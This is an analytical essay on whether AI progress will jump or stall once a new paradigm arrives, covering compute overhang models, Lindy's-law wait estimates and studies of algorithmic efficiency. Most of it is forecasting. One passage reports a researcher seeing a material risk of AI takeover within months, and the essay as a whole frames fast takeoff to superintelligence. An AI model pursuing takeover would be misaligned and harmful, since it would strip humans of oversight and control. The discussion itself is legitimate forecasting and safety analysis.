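Byrnes asks defenders of smooth progress to name a bottleneck that would let a new method do impressive things but hold it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. They argue that if some ingredient is an easy source of ability, developers will use it early, and something else will limit progress. Byrnes answers that this can't be true of every ingredient, so smooth progress requires an actual bottleneck, and he can't think of one. He adds that if researchers got stuck after understanding the brain in outline, they could turn to some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers for the details.

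Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, answered the challenge in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. He sees compute efficiency as the bottleneck. An early version of a brain-like method might need a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, although it would beat them at some specific tasks sooner. Researchers would need time to remove that inefficiency, and until then progress would also depend on how fast they could assemble or manufacture more computers. Greenblatt therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

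Greenblatt doesn't accept that a method with a simple core would take little work to develop. He says that much of a modern language model also has a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet the field needed many years to get from there to present systems. He also expects developers to combine an immature new method with language models or with imitation of human data, so that its first gains would blend into existing trends. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, because a person who automatically repeated whatever she had heard in the same situation would learn less than one who stopped to ask what it meant. Greenblatt answers that people do learn by imitating one another, and that developers only need some way to use human data, even one that doesn't resemble what brains do.

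Greenblatt estimates that, in Go, AlphaZero's method improved by two to four standard deviations of human playing strength for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, moving from a skilled amateur to clearly above the best human would require roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. This would take between two and a half and four years if developers had to wait for the largest training runs to grow fourfold a year, but developers who already had enough compute could do it in one training run.

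Another commenter used Byrnes's own example, the brain, to argue against him. Evolution can only keep changes that help immediately, so the brain's algorithm must have come together from parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are, say, twenty parts, an AI with only a few should already have some value, and finding the rest could take years. This is almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's nineteen insights. The commenter admitted that one of the twenty could still account for most of the value. Someone else pointed out that researchers might not rebuild the parts in the order they evolved. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

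That last reply seems right to me as a point about reverse engineering, though it applies only if researchers copy the brain.

 Researchers who build up from methods that already work would get something closer to evolution's sequence.

Greenblatt thinks a jump is possible but unlikely. Elsewhere in the thread, he gives about a 10 percent chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a sudden paradigm shift or burst of algorithmic progress will advance capabilities by the equivalent of at least two years. He gives only about a 3 percent chance that a small team with little hardware will go from unimpressive results to superintelligence within two weeks.

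### How idle compute enlarges a jump

Much of this disagreement comes down to how much compute is available when the new method first works. Two invented methods make the relationship exact. The old one gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute and the new one gains 15, and they score the same, 100 points, at some amount of compute $C^*$:

$$S_{\text{old}} = 100 + 10\log_{10}\frac{C}{C^*} \qquad S_{\text{new}} = 100 + 15\log_{10}\frac{C}{C^*}$$

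If researchers discover the new method when the field has compute $C$, and can use all of it at once, the jump is the difference between the two:

$$\text{jump} = 5\log_{10}\frac{C}{C^*}$$

The dates in the table are based on the assumption that compute grows fourfold a year. The last column is the jump divided by the old method's yearly gain of about six points.

| Compute at discovery | Years after $C^*$ | Old method | New method | Jump | Jump in years of old progress |
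|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C^*$ | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 × $C^*$ | 1.7 | 110 | 115 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 100 × $C^*$ | 3.3 | 120 | 130 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 × $C^*$ | 5.0 | 130 | 145 | 15 | 2.5 |

The same discovery causes no jump if it is made at $C^*$, but a jump of 10 points if it is made at a hundred times that compute. In either case, progress is 50 percent faster afterwards, as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate. With these slopes, the discontinuity in years is half the delay, so a ten-year discontinuity would require the discovery to come twenty years late. If the new method gained 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, a five-year delay would produce the same discontinuity.

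Some real improvements behave like the steeper curve. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the transformer's advantage over the previous design grew with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a technique like this with a compute-equivalent gain of three today might have a gain of a hundred if researchers found it years from now, when they had more compute. In the two-curve example, going from three to a hundred would take about 1,100 times more compute, or five years if compute grew fourfold a year.

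But Forethought also argues that growing compute makes such techniques easier to find. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would stand out in 2026, because at present scales it would still be far better than the older design. A method whose advantage grows with compute becomes harder to miss, which limits how late its discovery is likely to be. This holds only if somebody tries the method at scale, because researchers who test it on small machines, below $C^*$, will find that it does worse than the existing method.

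AI Impacts also argues that if adding hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time their systems reached any given level. Spare hardware can therefore magnify the effect of a discovery, but something else has to make the discovery sudden.

### Engineering, tuning and training

The derivation assumes that the new method makes full use of all available compute from its first day, which no real method does. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes guesses that engineering work, such as fitting the software to the chips, could make a hastily written first version about 20 times more efficient. Suppose the new method arrives when available compute is 100 × $C^*$, but its first version is 20 times less efficient than it could be. Its effective compute is then only 5 × $C^*$, so it scores about 110, while the old method scores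 120. The new method's arrival therefore doesn't raise the best available performance.

The new method matches the old one once engineers have cut the waste from a factor of 20 to about 4.6. If they remove all of it at a steady proportional rate over one year, and total compute stays fixed, the frontier is flat for nearly six months and then climbs ten points in the next six. The advance is as large as before, but it is spread over half a year.

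Tuning can take much longer than that when each test is expensive. Developers of language models spent about two years dividing their compute badly between model size and the amount of training text, until a 2022 study, known as Chinchilla after its model, corrected the mistake. Byrnes suggests this took so long because the error mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it meant paying for a series of large runs. He thinks researchers fixed it fairly soon after it became important, which would fit his general belief that people quickly get close to the best a method can do. He also says that he has no experience training language models and that their history is weak evidence about other paradigms.

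Training time also limits how sudden the jump can be. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to go from a random start to adult human ability in perhaps a couple of weeks, because developers would speed up the process before committing to a full run. If training needs as little compute as he expects, a team could also tune the system faster by running many tests in parallel, and engineering, tuning and training would do little to spread out the jump. If Greenblatt is right that the method will first work only on very large clusters, each experiment will be expensive and these stages could take years.

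### If pretraining stops paying

The jump looks larger if the old method stops improving before the new one arrives. Suppose the old method stops improving at $C^*$, while companies continue to add computers for other purposes. When the new method arrives at 100 × $C^*$, the best score rises from 100 to 130, which is 30 points instead of 10. The excess over the trend before the flat period is still 10 points, because the old method would have added the other 20 if it had kept improving. But anyone who had planned around the flat period would face the full 30-point rise.

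If the old method had stalled, it would also no longer produce ordinary gains that could narrow the gap or provide some of the new method's abilities early. Progress would then depend on the missing insight, as the argument from paradigm dependence requires.

Two responses to a flat period could weaken the effect. Companies that see no benefit from larger training runs may buy fewer chips, so the overhang would stop growing. Researchers would also have more reason to look for alternatives and might find the missing idea sooner. A large jump after pretraining stops producing gains is therefore most likely if the industry has other uses for its computers and the missing idea is hard to find.

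Byrnes's version could hold even if pretraining brought steady gains for another decade. By his estimate, the new method would overtake language models at less than a thousandth of the compute developers were using in 2022, so the overhang already exists, and those gains need not close it. His argument requires only that language models stop short of superintelligence, which they could do while still improving every year. Continued gains from pretraining would therefore hardly count against it, but a language model that carried out large, open-ended projects entirely by itself would.

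Byrnes guesses that the new paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away and says that nobody knows. One commenter found this reassuring and saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within ten years if language models fizzle out, given how long neuroscientists have looked for the brain's core algorithm without success. Another participant disagreed, pointing to the falling price of experiments. A training run with roughly the compute of a human lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later, which would let many more people try.

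## The view that waiting for discoveries produces stalls

Byrnes guesses that the next method is 5 to 25 years away. If he is right, and language models stop improving long before it arrives, there will be little progress in the years between. Supporters of the stall view think this is the most likely result of depending on new paradigms. They accept that progress would then have to come from discoveries, but they see no reason why discoveries should get larger or more frequent just because pretraining has stopped helping.

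### Taking away the steady part

Suppose some measure of AI rises by 10 units a year on average. Growth in compute steadily adds 8 of those units. Discoveries add the other 2, because each adds 4 units and they arrive at random, one every two years on average. Then suppose compute stops contributing and nothing else changes.

If discoveries arrive at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance that $t$ years pass without one is:

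$$P(\text{no discovery in } t \text{ years}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the chance that a particular three-year period passes without a discovery is $e^{-1.5}$, or about 22 percent. Over a decade, the chance of at least one three-year stretch without a discovery is about 81 percent.

| | While compute contributes | After compute stops contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress per year | 10 units | 2 units |
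| Progress in a year without a discovery | 8 units | 0 units |
| Size of one discovery | 4 units | 4 units |
| The same discovery in years of average progress | 0.4 | 2 |
| Typical deviation from the yearly average | 2.8 units | 2.8 units |

A discovery looks five times as big relative to the trend after the change only because the trend has slowed to a fifth of its old pace. Even then, it barely counts as a discontinuity. Under AI Impacts' formula, a discovery that comes after the average two-year wait scores zero, and none can score more than two years. A planner who relied on the old pace would instead notice that a decade brought about 20 units rather than 100.

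To keep average progress at 10 units, discoveries would have to become five times as large or as frequent. Those who expect jumps think idle compute could make discoveries larger, and those who expect smooth progress think a rich field could make them more frequent. The example assumes that neither happens, so it can't show that a stall is likely, only that losing a smooth input is not enough to produce leaps.

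It also leaves out discoveries that create new uses for compute. If a new method restored the missing 8 units a year, each year of waiting for it would leave progress 8 units behind. A four-month wait would lose about three months of normal progress, which few people would notice because model releases are irregular anyway. A three-year wait would lose nearly two and a half years.

### Who expects a missing method

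Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, is the most prominent researcher to say that AI needs new ideas again. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now back to research, "just with big computers". *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes a similar statement he made to Reuters a year earlier, though in that one he placed the age of scaling in the 2010s.

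His main reason is that models generalise far worse than people. They need much more practice to learn something, and they can excel at programming contests yet reintroduce a bug they have just fixed. He doesn't think a hundred times more scale would transform this. He expects present methods to "go some distance and then peter out". He estimates that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away.

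Sutskever clarified these remarks within days. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports him saying that scaling would keep improving models and that progress wouldn't stall, though "something important" would still be missing. Even in the interview, he thought companies with a stalled approach could earn enormous revenue, while competition kept their profits low. So he forecasts steady gains on most measures and a long wait for one particular ability.

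Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the field, think language models are the wrong route to AGI, but they differ on how much has to change. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* reports that LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning, while Marcus expects them to combine deep learning's insights with something else. The more of its current approach the field has to replace, the longer the delay one would expect.

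In early 2026, Marcus claimed in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that OpenAI's chief executive had come around to his view. But in the words Marcus quotes, Altman only bets that researchers can find another architecture that is as big an improvement as the transformer was. That bet doesn't imply that progress will stop until someone finds it.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on the returns to AI compute, expected "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much", and appreciable slowing from 2027. He thought developers could raise RL compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and then tenfold again, since OpenAI had already managed a training run of that size for GPT-4.5. That hundredfold increase would take two years if RL compute grew tenfold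 a year, and a little over three if it grew fourfold.

Ord said in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that scaling might matter about half as much from now on, and that nobody knows whether new ideas will revive it. He doesn't predict a standstill. In the invented example, halving the compute term would reduce progress from 10 units a year to 6.

A reply from Epoch AI, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, agrees with much of Ord's analysis but disputes how heavy the costs will be. Running a model for longer makes every use more expensive, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The reply also says that there is little data on RL scaling, and that developers have probably made RL much more efficient since the first reasoning models. If so, a tenfold increase in RL compute could improve models more than the early results suggest.

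### What 2026 has overtaken

Ord's expectation of a slight slowdown in 2026 now looks wrong. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports Altman saying in December that progress had accelerated sharply during the year and would accelerate again in 2027. Altman sells AI, so his claim alone is weak evidence, but people who worry about fast progress gave a similar account.

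Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter *AI #194* that many people shortened their forecasts after METR, which measures AI abilities, published a report on how much AI research was speeding up. By his account, Christiano now saw a material risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thought people had shortened their forecasts too much. Forecasts don't measure capability, but so many people probably wouldn't have shortened theirs during a marked slowdown.

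Ord had allowed that scores on METR's tests might keep rising because developers spent more compute on each answer. He had also said that RL mostly improves abilities with checkable results, so benchmarks would overstate progress elsewhere. Both points could be true of 2026. His main forecast starts in 2027, so it is still untested.

Sutskever's corrected position holds up better, because he said that improvement would continue. Some evidence also supports his claim that an ingredient is missing. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes an OpenAI model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. But he also says that this kind of failure had seemed to be over, and in *AI #197* he still preferred a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The weakness may therefore come from how OpenAI trained one model rather than from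 a limit of the whole approach.

No amount of progress short of AGI would refute Marcus's claim that scaling has not led to AGI, or LeCun's view that language models are the wrong starting point. Neither implies a stall on existing measures, so good results in 2026 are consistent with both. But those results reduce how much the missing method would have to add, at least on tasks that people already know how to test.

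### Lindy's law and the length of the wait

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, wrote *New Paradigms Won't Save You* in May 2026 to answer people who find the need for a new paradigm reassuring. He assumes for the sake of argument that one is needed and asks how long it would take to arrive.

He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so he expects another advance of that size in nine more years. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, so he expects an advance of that size in sixteen more. He gives a 25 percent chance that the first kind of advance comes within three years and the second within five, which is about as soon as many people who think language models alone will lead to AGI expect it to arrive.

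These figures follow from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the gap between two discoveries. There is then a 25 percent chance of being in the last quarter of the gap, where the time still to come is at most a third of the time already gone. If $t$ years have passed since the last discovery, the chance of the next one within $s$ years is:

$$P(\text{wait} \leq s) = \frac{s}{t+s}$$

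The table extends the calculation to longer waits, in years. The last column is based on a different model, in which discoveries arrive at a constant average rate, with the same median wait of nine years.

| Chance that the discovery has arrived | Lindy, from the transformer | Lindy, from deep learning | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 3 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 9 | 16 | 9 |
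| 75% | 27 | 48 | 18 |
| 90% | 81 | 144 | 30 |

Alexander emphasizes the short waits, but the same formula gives a 25 percent chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years, and the same chance that one the size of deep learning takes more than 48. He calls Lindy's law "a useful upper bound" because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. The law may well be pessimistic as a rough estimate, but its long tail makes it an odd choice of upper bound, and someone who expected a stall could also cite it.

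The formula uses no information about AI except the date of the last landmark. Applied to Alexander's list of landmarks, it would have predicted in 1970 that the successor to the multi-layer perceptron was three years away, when it was forty. In 2009 it would have predicted a wait of 42 years, but modern deep learning arrived the next year. The formula always predicts too short a wait in the first half of a gap and too long a wait in the second.

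The present may also be unusual. Far more people work on AI now than in most years since 2010, which should shorten the wait for a replacement to the existing method. But most of them are refining that method, which does little to bring a replacement closer.

Alexander says that growth in the number of researchers usually offsets the growing difficulty of discoveries, so the time between advances stays about constant. Taken literally, this supports something like the constant-rate model more than Lindy's law. The choice between them matters most once a stall has begun. After three years without an advance, the expected wait would be the same as before under a constant rate, but under Lindy's law the median wait for a transformer-sized advance would grow from nine years to twelve.

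The answer also depends on which landmark the wait is measured from. Measured from chains of thought in 2024, the median wait is two years and the 25th percentile is eight months. This calculation would be right if AGI needed only a modest discovery, but the sceptics think it needs a large one.

Alexander's more limited claim still holds. Both models give a 25 percent chance of a transformer-sized discovery within about three or four years, so needing a new paradigm does not by itself put AGI far away. A long stall is also quite possible.

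### Proposals already at hand

Alexander's second argument implies a much shorter pause. He says new paradigms have let scaling continue when old methods could no longer turn scale into results efficiently. Language models still can, he argues, so leading laboratories won't risk pursuing alternatives. If scaling stops working, he expects the laboratories to need only a few months to try the proposals already "lying around", after which progress would resume at the old rate. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has since published figures on its base models' prediction error over time, which are relevant to whether language models still scale efficiently.

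Lindy's law doesn't support the claim that a pause would last only a few months, because it gives a transformer-sized discovery only about a 5 percent chance of arriving within six months. For the pause to be that short, either someone must have already made the necessary discovery or a smaller one must be enough.

Some companies are already looking for new paradigms without waiting for current methods to stall. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research laboratories, founded over two years, that had raised $23 billion between them. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), accounts for about $8 billion of that. The total overstates funding for the search, because not all these companies want to replace language models. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, offers a platform for customising existing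 ones.

In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported an investor's claim that SSI would release its first model within days. Outside experts speculated that the model could keep changing its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, as it read new material, but Sutskever did not comment. The investor's remark and the speculation are not strong evidence for Alexander's claim about proposals at hand, though a working system of that kind would be.

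Sutskever doubts that there are many ideas to choose from. He told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and left more companies than ideas. Suppose, as in the earlier example of parallel search, that each group working alone would take 20 years on average to find a new method. If 29 groups followed independent paths, the first discovery would take about eight months on average. If they shared only five distinct ideas, and extra groups on the same idea did not speed up the search, it would take four years.

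Even a large stock of untested proposals may include none that works. If laboratories had 20 independent proposals, each with a 5 percent chance of success, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one would work. In that case, Alexander's figure of a few months might be about right. In the other 36 percent of cases, the laboratories would finish their trials with nothing and have to wait for a new invention, so an average delay would not describe either outcome.

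Sorting good proposals from bad ones could also take a while. Patel pointed out that the transformer did not become famous immediately, and that people adopted it as they saw it work at larger and larger scales. A company with 50 ideas might not be able to tell which was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that first demonstrations need little hardware, noting that AlexNet ran on two graphics processors and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. He agreed that building the best system takes much more.

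Alexander expects adoption to be quick because the computers already exist. Five years separated the transformer from ChatGPT, but he says developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they would not have to do again. This is plausible for hardware, but engineering and tuning would still take time.

Alexander's prediction that progress will resume at the old rate has the least support. Each new method has its own relation between compute and results, which need not match the last one's. Ord makes this point about pretraining, RL and compute used at answering time. Epoch AI's curves mostly became steeper with reasoning models, but a later method could just as well make them shallower. Alexander's history also has a selection effect, because a list of landmarks includes the methods that restored progress and omits the ones that disappointed. Even so, his list contains a 43-year gap,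 from 1967 to 2010. The field was tiny then and its computers were weak, so there is little reason to expect a repeat, but the gap shows that the next method may not arrive when people want it.

### Would AI researchers shorten a stall?

AI systems now do some of the work of AI research, and they would continue to do it even if their abilities stopped improving. In the invented example, doubling the rate of discovery would cut the average wait from two years to one, and the chance of three empty years from 22 percent to 5 percent. Average progress would still be only 4 units a year. Getting back to 10 units without help from compute would take five times the original rate of discovery.

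How much AI can raise that rate depends on which parts of the search are slow. Suppose a typical two-year wait consists of one year of thinking and programming, which AI can speed up, and one year of experiments, which it can't. AI that did its part ten times faster would reduce the wait to 1.1 years, and even infinitely fast AI could not reduce it below one year. A stall might ease this limit, because companies that no longer gained from bigger training runs could use their computers for experiments. If Sutskever is right about their revenue, they would also have the money to continue.

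The timing of the stall also matters, because later AI systems could do more to help end it. The systems of 2020 could have done almost nothing. METR's report on the speed-up of AI research changed many people's forecasts in late 2026, and if language models stop improving in 2028 or 2030, they will be even better assistants by then. Alexander relies on this when he suggests that discoveries will come faster than Lindy's law predicts, and Altman, in the remark Marcus quotes, would use AI to look for the next architecture.

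AI would struggle to help end a stall if the missing ability that caused it is also needed to find a new paradigm. AI should be able to help a great deal with writing code, running trials and fixing inefficient software, where a program can check the result. No program can check whether an idea deserves years of support while it still performs worse than the standard method. If present systems generalise as badly as Sutskever believes, they may be poor at making that judgement, and AI would then shorten the wait for a promising idea much less than the time needed to test it.

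## Whether past gains came from few discoveries or many

The smooth view assumes that many small improvements would continue whatever happened to pretraining. If most past gains came from one or two inventions, the field would have much less to fall back on.

### Compute needed for a fixed result

Researchers have two main ways to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. They can fit a statistical model to published results, or retrain old and new designs under the same conditions.

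Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), used published results. This is the source of the eight-month halving time. They gathered more than 400 language models with scores on three standard collections of text, and about 231 of these, from 2012 to 2023, came with enough detail to use. They then fitted a scaling law that includes the date:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

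Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), $D$ is the amount of training text, $Y$ is the year of publication and $Y_0$ is a reference year. The other letters are fitted constants. Without the exponential factors, this is an ordinary scaling law. These factors let a later model do better with the same $N$ and $D$, and their size gives the rate of algorithmic progress.

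In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 6.1 months, with a 90 percent interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Across all the versions they compared, the halving time ranges from under two months to nearly two years, with a median of 7.5 months. The median rate would imply a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but no comparison within their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

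They also estimated the transformer's contribution. It typically cut the loss by about 5 percent, equivalent to using 9.6 times more compute, with a 90 percent interval from 4.3 to 34.5. That is about 23 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress. By this estimate the transformer was a major contributor, but about three-quarters of the gain came from elsewhere, and much of that could have come from small improvements.

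### Taking a modern model apart

To test whether past gains came from few discoveries or many, Gundlach and colleagues built a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Older component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
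| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| Normalising signals before each block | Normalising after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.87× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

Even these modest figures overstate the combined effect when multiplied. The researchers expected from the separate results that reverting four components at once would reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.43, but they measured a factor of only 1.33. Old components work better with one another than with new ones, so reverting one part of a modern system exaggerates what the new part contributed. The researchers also found that papers introducing a technique tend to report larger gains than later tests do. For both reasons, multiplying the gains claimed in the literature gives too high a total.

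The researchers then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading language model design before 2017, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. At this small scale, the transformer was only 6.28 times as efficient. Including published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better training data, raised the total gain to about 60-fold. The gain they were trying to explain was 22,000-fold, more than 350 times larger.

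They found most of the missing gain by training both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage was 6.28 times at the loss of 5.3 used in the first comparison, and 26 times at a loss of 4.4, which takes a larger model to reach. They then extended the two curves to the largest training runs of 2023, at about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which gave the following breakdown. The last column shows each gain's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

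| Source of the gain | Gain by 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to transformer | 725× | 74% |
| Chinchilla's correction to the balance of model size and text | 3.7× | 15% |
| All other improvements they included | 2.6× | 11% |
| Total | about 6,930× | 100% |

This is equivalent to about two equally important inventions in eleven years, by the earlier formula for the effective number of contributions. At least for pretraining, that is evidence against the premise that AI software improves mainly through many small contributions.

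The total of 6,930 leaves a factor of about 13 in Ho and colleagues' estimate unexplained. Dividing their 22,000 by 6,930 gives only 3.2, but the 22,000-fold gain covers nine years, whereas Gundlach and colleagues spread theirs over eleven, at 2.23 times a year. Over eleven years, an eight-month halving time would produce a gain of about 93,000. Better data and many small improvements could account for part of the gap. So could errors in the original estimate, because laboratories with the most compute also tended to have the best algorithms, which makes their effects hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 note by Parker Whitfill suggesting that correcting for this could make measured algorithmic progress ten times smaller.

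### An advantage that grows with compute

A scale-independent improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. A scale-dependent improvement saves a larger proportion as runs grow, usually because the new design has a larger exponent in its scaling law. Suppose an old and a new design reach the same loss $L^*$ at compute $C^*$, but have exponents of 0.06 and 0.09:

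$$L_{\text{old}} = L^*\left(\frac{C}{C^*}\right)^{-0.06} \qquad L_{\text{new}} = L^*\left(\frac{C}{C^*}\right)^{-0.09}$$

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute the old design needs to match the new one. Dividing that by the new design's own compute $C$ gives its advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \left(\frac{C}{C^*}\right)^{\frac{0.09}{0.06}-1} = \left(\frac{C}{C^*}\right)^{0.5}$$

| New design's compute | Compute the old design needs | Advantage | Years after $C^*$, at fourfold growth |
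|---|---|---|---|
| $C^*$ | $C^*$ | 1× | 0 |
| 100 × $C^*$ | 1,000 × $C^*$ | 10× | 3.3 |
| 10,000 × $C^*$ | 1,000,000 × $C^*$ | 100× | 6.6 |
| 1,000,000 × $C^*$ | 1,000,000,000 × $C^*$ | 1,000× | 10.0 |

With compute growing fourfold a year, the advantage doubles every year. Someone who measured against the old design would report that algorithms became twice as efficient every year for a decade, although nobody had invented anything after the first day. Forethought describes the same mistake, in which one invention's growing lead is mistaken for a steady supply of new ones. Gundlach and colleagues show how large the effect can be by calculating efficiency gains for a series of ever larger transformers with a fixed design. Efficiency grows by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

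This would explain why Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with so little. Their main formula gives every design the same exponents and lets the transformer cut the loss by a fixed percentage. The transformer's estimated gain therefore hardly changes with scale, rising from 8.4 times at $10^{22}$ operations to 9.6 times at $10^{25}$. If transformers have a steeper curve, the extra improvement in later, larger models can appear in the formula as an effect of the date. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents could change over time, and these predicted held-out results about as well as the main one, so their data don't settle the matter.

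The extrapolation is still a weak point in the newer account. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, which implies a training run of roughly $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations. Reaching the 2023 frontier from there means extending the curves by a factor of around 60,000, so small errors in the exponents matter a great deal. In the example above, changing the old design's exponent from 0.06 to 0.07 would reduce the advantage in the last row from 1,000 to about 50.

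Earlier measurements of the exponents also differ. A 2021 study of speech models found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, while a 2022 study of translation found little difference between transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that very few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and that better tuning at each size might narrow the gap. A figure like 725 therefore makes the transformer's share of the total look much more certain than it is, though the gap did widen within the range they tested.

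### Did the transformer break a trend?

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the transformer in 2021, while looking for events that would show which of them was right. Christiano said he would be surprised by a clever idea that helped more than quadrupling compute, and that the size of jump that surprised him was shrinking as the field grew. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have surprised him by that standard in 2017. Christiano read the translation results in the original paper as a gain of about 100 times for English to German and 10 times for English to French. He conceded that gains this large were evidence against his view, though from only one case among many.

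A reader who recalculated the gains from the same paper got results ranging from no speed-up to more than 300 times, depending on the comparison. The paper's translation results are too ambiguous to be strong evidence for either side.

Christiano said the switch from LSTMs to transformers had too small an effect to count as a break, but that he would be surprised if one idea made the difference between a method that didn't scale and one that did. Gwern replied in the comments that the transformer had done exactly that. He said hardly anyone had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, because beyond that size they gained little from extra compute. Without the transformer, he thought, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a large recurrent network (the family that includes LSTMs), seen poor results and given up. In his view, the field would then have plateaued, with an overhang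 growing for as long as the better design went undiscovered.

Christiano replied that LSTMs struggled at about the scale researchers were already using, so the transformer arrived roughly when the field needed it. He agreed that there would be a fast takeoff if the methods in use stopped improving at $10^{25}$ operations while researchers had $10^{30}$ available, but he said the transformer was not an example of that. He also said that nobody can observe what would have happened without the transformer. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, was already a popular addition to LSTMs, and other researchers would have kept working on it.

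The later experiments support Gwern's claim about the slopes but can't confirm the plateau. The largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 11 million parameters, well short of the size at which he thought LSTMs plateau. If LSTMs do plateau at larger sizes, the transformer's true advantage at the frontier is greater than 725-fold, and it would eventually become infinite because no amount of compute would let an LSTM catch up.

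Christiano's point about attention affects how inventions are counted. The comparison is between a transformer and a plain LSTM, so it measures the combined effect of all the differences between them. Researchers had developed attention and other parts of the transformer separately over several years. What is counted as one invention can therefore include several discoveries, although they may have been worth much less before someone combined them.

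### What has improved since 2018

Byrnes reviewed the later period in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, relying heavily on the LSTM experiments. He sorts the improvements into five groups:

- changes to the core learning algorithm, such as network design and optimisers
- techniques that let models handle much longer texts
- engineering that fits the software to particular chips and training set-ups
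- better training data
- changes that efficiency figures don't capture well, such as human feedback, RL for reasoning and the use of tools

Excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he estimates a gain of less than tenfold from core learning algorithms between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30 percent a year. He multiplies perhaps a factor of three for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, by less than 1.5 for the components in the experiments and another two for techniques the experiments omitted.

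Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had suggested a much higher rate of about four times a year. He described a steady supply of small gains of about 1.2 times, some of about two times and an occasional one of about ten. Byrnes suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, loses efficiency because they are harder to coordinate, and then restores it with better software, Byrnes would count the result only as more compute, and not also as better algorithms.

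Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small training project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and nanochat costs $73. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might divide up:

| Source | Possible saving |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
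| Engineering | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

He chose these factors to fit the total, so the table shows only that his account is consistent with nanochat. Still, it suggests that many small, overlooked contributions may have come from better training data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, while nanochat uses a carefully selected collection of educational material. Gains from data barely show up in studies that measure loss on a fixed text, although better data can greatly improve what a model can do.

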